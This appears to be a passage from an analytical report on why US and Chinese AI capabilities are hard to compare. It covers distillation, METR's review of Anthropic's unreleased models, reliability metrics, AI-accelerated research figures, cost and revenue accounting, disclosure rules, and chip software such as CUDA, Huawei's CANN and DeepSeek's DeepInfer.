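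If a distilled model can repair software, its users can repair software with it, so a snapshot of current capabilities should count its score. But the score may not show that the developer could have reached that level alone, or could continue without access to a teacher. The score can also overstate the student's ability on other kinds of work, because the student learns mainly what the developer asked the teacher about. The student's compute and cost figures leave out what the teacher's developer spent. Testifying to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood similarly accused Chinese companies of building near-frontier models without paying for the innovation behind them.

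A model distilled from several others can then be trained on problems whose answers software can check, so it may surpass all of them at some skills. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded that China "can never get ahead of us" because it distills American models, but that doesn't follow.

The cleanest way to measure distillation's effect would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but only the developer could do this. Outsiders can make a rough estimate by checking whether Chinese progress slows now that American companies have stronger defenses, as it should if distillation matters as much as the agencies think. But tighter American rules on renting chips could equally cause a slowdown.

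### Models that outsiders have not seen

To know what a laboratory can do today, an evaluator needs information about its unreleased models, which developers seldom publish. The best public evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, at the company's invitation.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three recent unreleased models from METR's report, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. Model 2 was therefore at least three months old and still unreleased when METR published its findings on November 5. The two months that ChinaTalk adds to the American lead would have been too few for that model.

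thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's explanation that Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the roughly 100-page report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state only what access it had, that redactions existed, and whether its findings depended on them. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The reason is plausible, but it would justify keeping almost any important fact about a laboratory private.

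METR's report covers one company. Without an equivalent report on Chinese laboratories, a scorecard could include unreleased models only for the United States.

### Reliability over repeated runs

A company that wants a model to process invoices needs it to be right every time, which an average score doesn't measure. Evaluators can measure reliability by running each task several times, but they score the repeated attempts differently. Artificial Analysis uses two rules within one index, according to its list of methods. It runs each of the 80 data analysis tasks in AA-AnalystAgent five times and gives credit only if all five attempts succeed, a rule called pass^5. It runs each of the 1,117 office software tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA three times and uses pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts.

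The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 90 percent chance on every task:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 59% |

A model that averages 90 percent could have a pass^5 score, the chance of passing a task in all five attempts, anywhere from 59 to 90 percent. The score is 59 percent (0.9^5) if failures are spread evenly over the tasks, and 90 percent if the model always fails the same ones. Pass^5 therefore can't be calculated from a published average. If an evaluator ran each task only once, the evaluator did not measure reliability, and disclosing more results would not help.

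### How much AI contributes to research

A laboratory whose models speed up its own research may pull ahead faster than its current scores suggest. No outside benchmark measures that speed-up, so the three leading American laboratories publish their own figures.

| Laboratory | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Code changes handed over entirely to AI agents | 7.5% (April 2026) | 11.9% (September 2026) |
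| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude leads under supervision | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Success rate of agents working alone on research tasks that take people two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

Anthropic's figures come from Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, and OpenAI's come from its own *Research acceleration* (2026). All three figures are rising quickly, but nothing else in the table is comparable. An agent could complete half of the tasks in OpenAI's sample and still lead hardly any of OpenAI's research, and a code change is a much smaller unit than a research project.

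Google DeepMind also keeps a private capability index, which it described in October 2026. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the index combines 92 tests and rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 afterward. This 30 percent increase in pace was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra investment and computing power, not help from AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

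A finding of no significant acceleration does not rule one out. With only about half a year of data after April, the index might miss a real speed-up of 30 percent. Google's leaders talk as if there is one. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in October that the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. In late November, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credited such self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities. Google released several more models between the report and that interview, so the picture may have changed, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

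Anthropic's private version of Epoch's index shows a larger speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share. Read literally, that means Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

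Anthropic's figure of 1.9 and Google's of 1.3 don't establish that AI has helped Anthropic more, because the two companies split their data at different dates and use different tests. Google's figure is at the bottom of the range that METR thought possible for Anthropic. METR also warned that Anthropic's index favors tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

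Staff surveys are worse evidence. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from quick, informal polls and because one person's speed-up is not the same as a company's. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that implies agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the 12 times that Anthropic employees reported.

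### What the six million dollars paid for

Development costs combine secrecy with different rules. The best-known figure is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3 in its technical report, and many people took it for the cost of building the model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the chip time for V3's official training by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

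DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs, as the company stated. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That amount overstates the cost of V3, because DeepSeek could use the servers for many models over several years. The full cost of V3 lies between the two figures, and only DeepSeek could calculate it.

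American figures have the same gap. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of released models. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, planned to release it in June, and then abandoned it, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the cost of training such a model at up to $400 million. DeepSeek's rule counts only the official training of a released model, so it would exclude the cost of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

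The $400 million figure is an outside analyst's upper estimate for a 2026 model, while the $5.6 million figure is DeepSeek's notional rent for a 2024 model, so the ratio of about 70 between them is not a reliable measure of DeepSeek's efficiency. A fair comparison needs the same list of costs on both sides, including experiments, abandoned models, data and staff.

### The price of a token and the cost of a solved task

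Costs can be hard to compare even though prices are public. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI searched for American models that were neither much weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified, so the cost comparison includes just one American model. CAISI then averaged the cost of running each model over the tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

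The cost of a task depends on how many tokens of each kind a model uses as well as on their prices. Companies charge separately for new input, for repeated input that their servers have stored, and for output. At the time, V4 Pro's prices per million tokens were $1.74, $0.0145 and $3.48, and GPT-5.4 mini's were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. These invented tasks show the effect:

| Task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
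|---|---|---|
| Long agent task: 400,000 tokens of new input, 19.6 million repeated, 100,000 of output | $1.33 | $2.22 |
| Science question: 1,000 tokens of input, 10,000 of output | 3.7 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Same question, but V4 Pro writes 15,000 tokens | 5.4 cents | 4.6 cents |

V4 Pro is much cheaper on the long task because DeepSeek charges about a fifth as much for repeated input. On the science question, its lower price per output token stops making it cheaper once it writes about a quarter more than its rival.

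Failures add to the cost too:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

CAISI's cost comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A model that costs $1 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per solved task, while one that costs $1.50 an attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time costs $1.88. CAISI's method avoids rewarding a model for giving up cheaply, but it limits the comparison to easier tasks. On the hacking puzzles, where each model scored about 32 percent, it covers at most a third of the benchmark. CAISI also excluded both held-out tests from the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench because its cost method can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

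Prices can also change faster than evaluations are updated. Later in May, DeepSeek permanently cut V4 Pro's prices by 75 percent. If CAISI had repeated its calculation with the same answers and the same GPT-5.4 mini prices, V4 Pro would have been cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on every benchmark, by 65 to 88 percent.

The choice of American model matters just as much. Baytech Consulting compares V4 Pro's new price of $0.87 per million output tokens with $30 for GPT-5.5, about 34 times as much. But the South China Morning Post reported that running Artificial Analysis's whole index cost $268 with V4 Pro and about 12 times as much with GPT-5.5. The gap was most likely smaller because V4 Pro used more tokens. Later that year, after OpenAI had cut its own prices, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* put a newer DeepSeek model at $0.03 per index task and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored one point higher,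 at $0.05. So the Chinese price advantage in 2026 was 34-fold, 12-fold or less than twofold, depending on the models compared and whether the price was per token or per task.

### Two ways to count revenue

Revenue measures use, but analysts often cite it as a sign of who is ahead. In late September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that the company had told investors it was close to $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* attributes the difference to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as AWS and Google Cloud, which OpenAI does not.

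Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) adds that investors started from $40 billion for August and applied the 70 percent growth OpenAI had told them about. That gives $68 billion, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) says CNBC reported the same figure. The two accounts are compatible if the $40 billion already included partner sales.

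Whether OpenAI or Anthropic leads depends on how their totals are counted. Business Today puts OpenAI behind, with $50 billion against the $65 billion that Anthropic reported for the end of July, but the two totals follow different rules. Counted roughly in Anthropic's way, OpenAI had $68 billion to $70 billion at the end of September and may have been ahead. The dates are also two months apart, which matters for companies growing this fast.

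Annualized revenue is a weak measure even when companies follow the same rule, since they often calculate it by multiplying one month's sales by 12. A leaked prospectus put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. At its July 2026 rate, the company would take in $5.4 billion in a single month. Both figures can be right, but they give very different impressions of the company's size.

### What developers have to disclose

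Governments can learn facts about models that a public scorecard has to leave blank, because some laws require developers to disclose more to regulators than to the public. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. They must also document facts such as parameter count and training compute, but need only give these to the EU's AI Office on request. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, and its SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but neither law requires them to publish a model's size or compute. Chinese rules require providers of public AI services to explain the source and scale of their training data when regulators inspect them.

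Companies vary widely in how much they voluntarily disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100. IBM got 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many models but scored below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which keep the weights of their strongest models private. Weights alone reveal little about data, compute or use. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and companies were most secretive about training data and compute. The 2025 edition also changed the questions, so the fall overstates or understates the real change by an unknown amount.

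OpenAI also wants the law to cover AI's role in research, by requiring laboratories to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement. If such a law let each company choose its own measure, the required reports would be as hard to compare as the figures in the table above, which cover code changes, supervised projects and tasks of two to four hours.

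## Missing and incomparable facts about software

Comparisons of two countries' AI usually also cover the software around the models, which has four layers. The lowest is the code that runs a model's calculations on a chip, such as CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) for the Ascend AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Most developers don't write for CUDA or CANN directly. They use the second layer, frameworks, which are general programs for training models, such as PyTorch, or for serving them to many users at once, such as vLLM and SGLang. The third layer is agent tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which are scaffolds that companies offer as products. The fourth is applications, such as ChatGPT, which are the programs that most people open.

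| Layer | Measure an evaluator would want | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chip code | Output per chip and per dollar, for the same model on each chip | Public tests of Nvidia and AMD chips; mostly developers' own figures for Huawei's |
| Frameworks | Engineering time to move a model to another chip | Patch counts and scattered reports |
| Agent tools | Gain in score when only the tool changes | A few experiments, mostly with American tools |
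| Applications | How much people use them, and for what | Downloads, monthly users, web visits, revenue |

### Speed on a chip

Better software can speed up a chip as much as a new generation of hardware. SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, measures how fast different chips answer requests with the same open-weight models. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) used it in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* to follow DeepSeek V4 Pro for six weeks after its April release. On Nvidia's B200 chips, output rose from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000. AMD's MI355X chips at first gave each user only one or two tokens a second, which is slower than people read. AMD's engineers then raised output more than a hundredfold in 26 days.

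Any ranking of chips needs a date because software updates can change it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a week in August when the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar, until a vLLM update changed the order again.

The result also depends on how quickly each user wants an answer. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens cost 5.4 times as much on AMD's MI355X as on Nvidia's GB200 system at the slowest of three response speeds, but only 6 percent more at the fastest.

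Comparisons of the United States and China have a bigger gap. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists four Nvidia systems and one AMD system for V4 Pro, but none from Huawei. Even with a Huawei row, the dollar figures would be hard to compare, because the two countries have no common market for chips and an evaluator would have to choose whose prices to use. The United States restricts Nvidia's sales to China, and Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei's attempts to export Ascend chips to the Gulf and Southeast Asia fizzled under American pressure.

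### Moving a model between chips

The difficulty of leaving CUDA matters more to a Chinese laboratory than any speed test, but hardly anyone has measured it. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two jobs to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. DeepSeek V4 Flash graded other models' answers, and a version of it with vision answered questions about images. Both jobs eventually ran correctly, but Yu first had to make 12 changes to the source code of the plugin that connects vLLM to Ascend chips and switch off several features that would have made the models faster. The grading job worked best with about four streams of requests at once. At six, total output fell and each stream ran at about a fifth of its former speed. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after crashes.

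Yu concludes that engineering effort, more than the hardware price, dominates the cost of using such chips. That is plausible, but Yu counts patches, not hours, and gives no matching count for Nvidia chips. The study covers one machine, one line of serving software and an Ascend generation older than the 950 that DeepSeek now uses.

Nvidia's software has faults too. Its serving program, TensorRT-LLM, assumed that one of a model's internal dimensions was always 4,096, but V4 Pro's is 7,168. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for over a week the default settings produced invalid text without crashing. Yu found similar silent errors on Ascend. A model that starts up on a chip may still give wrong answers, so a portability test also has to check the answers.

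Ascend programmers also have less help than CUDA programmers. According to *AgenticCANN* (2026), they must divide the data into pieces that fit the chip's small fast memory and schedule the transfers by hand, with very little public example code. The main difficulty on Ascend is getting code to compile, whereas on CUDA it is making code fast. *MindVL* (2025) reports that simple adaptations of CUDA-based training frameworks to Ascend are costly and run slower.

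AI agents may soon change this. Gao, Pan and Su (2026) note in *CANN Bench* that agents can already write, compile and tune kernels, the small programs that do a chip's calculations. They built a benchmark that scores AI-written Ascend kernels against the hardware's limits, because Ascend developers lacked a shared scale. An evaluator could extend this by having one agent write the same kernels for CUDA and CANN, though the results would partly reflect the agent's training, which would have included far more CUDA code.

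A simpler measure is whether a software stack can run a new model well on its release day. Only CUDA could do this for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. For V4, both CUDA and Huawei's CANN could, but AMD's software could not. Shan and colleagues treat this as a sign of how far Huawei has come, and it is good evidence. But DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's Ascend chips in mind, so the result may not carry over to models from laboratories that don't work with Huawei. The measure also can't be checked publicly for closed models.

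### Separating the agent tool from the model

Benchmark scores are usually attributed to the model, but they also depend on the agent tool it runs in. GPT-5.5's ExploitBench scores, for example, differ by 12 points between its best and worst tools. Z.ai got its CyberGym result for GLM-5.1 using Claude Code, so part of a Chinese model's score may be due to American software. Running several models in several tools would separate the two effects. If every model gains about ten points on moving from one tool to another, the gain comes from the tool. If only one model gains, its developer probably trained it to work with that tool. Public results cover only some of these combinations of models and tools.

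### Copies, users, visits and tokens

The usual evidence for the spread of Chinese models is downloads from Hugging Face. Goujon and colleagues count about 2.2 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025 and 1.6 billion of American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for over 1.4 billion, nearly two-thirds of the Chinese total. JPMorganChase, by contrast, cites estimates that the two countries only reached parity that year.

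The counting rule could explain the disagreement. Goujon and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's release, to measure interest in new models. This leaves out older models that people still download. If many of those are American, the rule turns a tie into a Chinese lead. JPMorganChase doesn't state a rule for its estimate, so nobody can check this from the two reports alone.

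Other counts are harder to interpret. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, but it also concluded that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in adoption. Both can be true because the growth started from a small base. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts over 100,000 models that people have built from Qwen. This is a closer measure of use than downloads, since someone had to modify each model, but many of these models may have no users.

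Download figures count copies rather than use. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated test may download the same file every hour. A download of a tiny phone model counts as much as a download of a flagship model. The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be downloaded, so the American total leaves out the models that Americans use most.

The size of the Western lead over China in AI applications depends on whether one counts users or website visits. Among the 20 AI products with the most monthly users in June 2026, Goujon and colleagues found eight American ones with about 1.4 billion users in total and 11 Chinese ones with about 1.3 billion. Among the 20 most visited AI websites, Western companies had over 15 billion visits and Chinese ones about 1 billion.

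The user totals also count people once for each product they use. ChatGPT's app had almost 995 million users, about 70 percent of the American total, while the largest Chinese app, ByteDance's Doubao, had 324 million, about a quarter of the Chinese total. Because Chinese users are spread over more apps, the Chinese total probably includes more double counting.

Comparisons of business software use a third unit, money. In 2024, 37 American companies each earned over $1 billion from software subscriptions, and no Chinese company did. Most of that revenue has nothing to do with AI, and Luong points out that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. If people in both countries used AI equally, revenue would still make Chinese use look lower.

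Usage figures miss some foreign use of a country's models. Goujon and colleagues describe how the American company Coinbase cut its AI costs partly by sending its engineers' requests to Chinese open-weight models by default. If Coinbase runs such a model on its own or rented servers, its engineers' requests add no users to a Chinese app, bring the developer little or no revenue, and may add only one download.

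Tokens processed measure work done, but the counts that routing services publish for each model are incomplete. These services, such as OpenRouter, pass developers' requests to many companies' models. Their counts cover only requests from developers who chose a router, often to switch between cheap models. They leave out requests sent directly to OpenAI or DeepSeek, as well as models that companies run themselves.

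A developer's own token count isn't much easier to compare. If a request has 98,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a company that counts everything will report 99 times as many tokens as one that counts only output. A company could also more than triple its token count with the same chips by giving its users a weaker model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 24 trillion tokens a day with the small V4 Flash but only 6.9 trillion with V4 Pro.

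### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's move from Nvidia to Huawei shows how a claim about software can change as people repeat it. In May 2026 JPMorganChase wrote that DeepSeek had "reportedly" trained V4 on Huawei's chips. In June Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported more narrowly that Huawei chips had refined a DeepSeek model, and that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. Refining usually means the later stages of training, which can need far less computing than the main run. Shan and colleagues make the narrowest and best-supported claim, that Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's traffic since V4's release.

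Outsiders can rarely check which chips a model was trained on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models and found no public evidence of the training chips for at least 40 percent. It also found that models behave measurably differently when they run on hardware other than the kind they were trained on. CAISI tested DeepSeek on its own servers, so its scores might differ slightly from what customers get from Ascend chips.

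The evidence on serving has improved. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core libraries on September 30. In December it published DeepInfer, the code that serves its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, with figures from two hours of live operation. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, the typical answer began after 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

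TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives enough figures to compare the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200:

| Measure | Ascend 950DT as a share of a Blackwell card |
|---|---|
| Peak computing speed (8-bit numbers) | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth | 50% |
| Writing answers | about 30% |
| Reading prompts | 33% |
| Revenue per hour at DeepSeek's prices | 37% |

The share of theoretical speed is a poor measure for comparing different chips. Writing text depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by that measure DeepSeek's software gets only 60 percent as much out of the Ascend chip as out of Blackwell. Measured by peak speed, the software seems to get 1.8 times as much out of Ascend, which has 17 percent of Blackwell's peak speed but writes 30 percent as much text. The memory comparison is fairer for this kind of work, though people who want to praise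 Huawei's software can truthfully quote the peak-speed figure.

If both chips had served the same requests at the speeds in the table, Ascend's revenue would have been 30 to 33 percent of Blackwell's. It was 37 percent, so the two groups of chips probably handled different mixes of requests. DeepSeek's live figures also depend heavily on caching, which lets the servers reuse text they have already processed. At TecnoAndroid's rate, one Ascend card would need almost four seconds to read 98,000 new tokens, so a delay of 277 milliseconds before an answer starts mostly reflects how much of the prompt was already cached.

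Software also made much of the difference here. TecnoAndroid reports that output per Ascend card had risen 2.75 times, partly because DeepSeek spread the model over 64 cards instead of 32. The newer figure of 30 percent of Nvidia's speed does not show that Huawei has fallen from the 60 percent in an older Tom's Hardware headline, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. The older figure compares a different Ascend chip with the H100, which is older than Blackwell.

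Independent testers have measured other parts of the system but not this one. Yu used older chips. Shan and Patel tested memory speed on an Ascend 950PR, the cheaper counterpart to the 950DT that DeepSeek uses, and found that Huawei sells variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. In June, Shan and colleagues said they had results for Huawei and planned to compare it with Nvidia's H200 and B200 on the same benchmark, as a scorecard requires.

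### A test that both sides could run

DeepSeek's DeepInfer is a useful starting point because it runs on both Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under a license that lets anyone use it. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes that a full service also needs a separate cache system and software to spread requests across machines. An outside evaluator would have to add the same cache system and request software for both chips. The evaluator should also test each chip with the fastest software available for it, since DeepSeek may have tuned one version more carefully than the other.

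The test should include V4.1 Flash and at least one open-weight model that no chipmaker helped to design. Numerical precision is harder to settle because InferenceX runs V4 Pro mainly with 4-bit numbers, which the Ascend 950DT handles poorly, while the settings in SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* for Ascend use 8-bit ones. The evaluator could let each chip use its best format, provided the model scores equally well on a benchmark in each format. Yu used a similar check, with benchmarks of questions about images, to confirm that the vision model was working.

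The requests should resemble real use. SGLang's settings are for 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so results from them would be a poor guide to performance at DeepSeek's 98,000-token average. AgentX, the part of InferenceX that replays real coding sessions, is much closer to that average, with a median input of 88,000 tokens. Every run should start with the same cache and cover a range of response speeds. The report should also give the date, the software versions and the exact variant of the chip.

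Modern serving software guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the correct guesses, so its speed depends on how predictable the text is. Shan and colleagues explain that Huawei publishes the time per step, which users can combine with the number of correct guesses on their own text. Both sides could usefully report speed this way.

With tests like these, some software rows of a scorecard could hold comparable results. The others should stay empty for now:

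| Measure | Can both sides run it the same way? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, same model and requests | Yes | InferenceX results for Nvidia and AMD | Empty; DeepSeek's own figures only |
| Days until V4 Pro ran well | Yes | 0 on Nvidia | 0 on Huawei |
| AI-written kernels against the hardware's limit | Yes, with the same tasks on both chips | Empty | CANN Bench |
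| Gain in score from the agent tool | Yes | 12 points for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench | Empty |
| Engineering hours to move a model | Yes, but nobody has | Empty | Empty; 12 patches, hours unknown |
| Downloads in 2025, within a year of release | Only for open-weight models | 1.6 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Tokens written for users | Only if companies disclose them | Empty | Empty |
| People who use AI at work each week | Only by survey | Empty | Empty |

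A survey is probably the best way to fill the last row. Someone who uses a Chinese model inside an American product may not know which model it is, but can still report how often they use AI and for what. Asking the same questions in both countries would also avoid counting people more than once when they use several apps. Official progress reports would not be a substitute. China's government aims for AI applications, agents and devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027, but Goujon and colleagues call such targets vague and hard to quantify.
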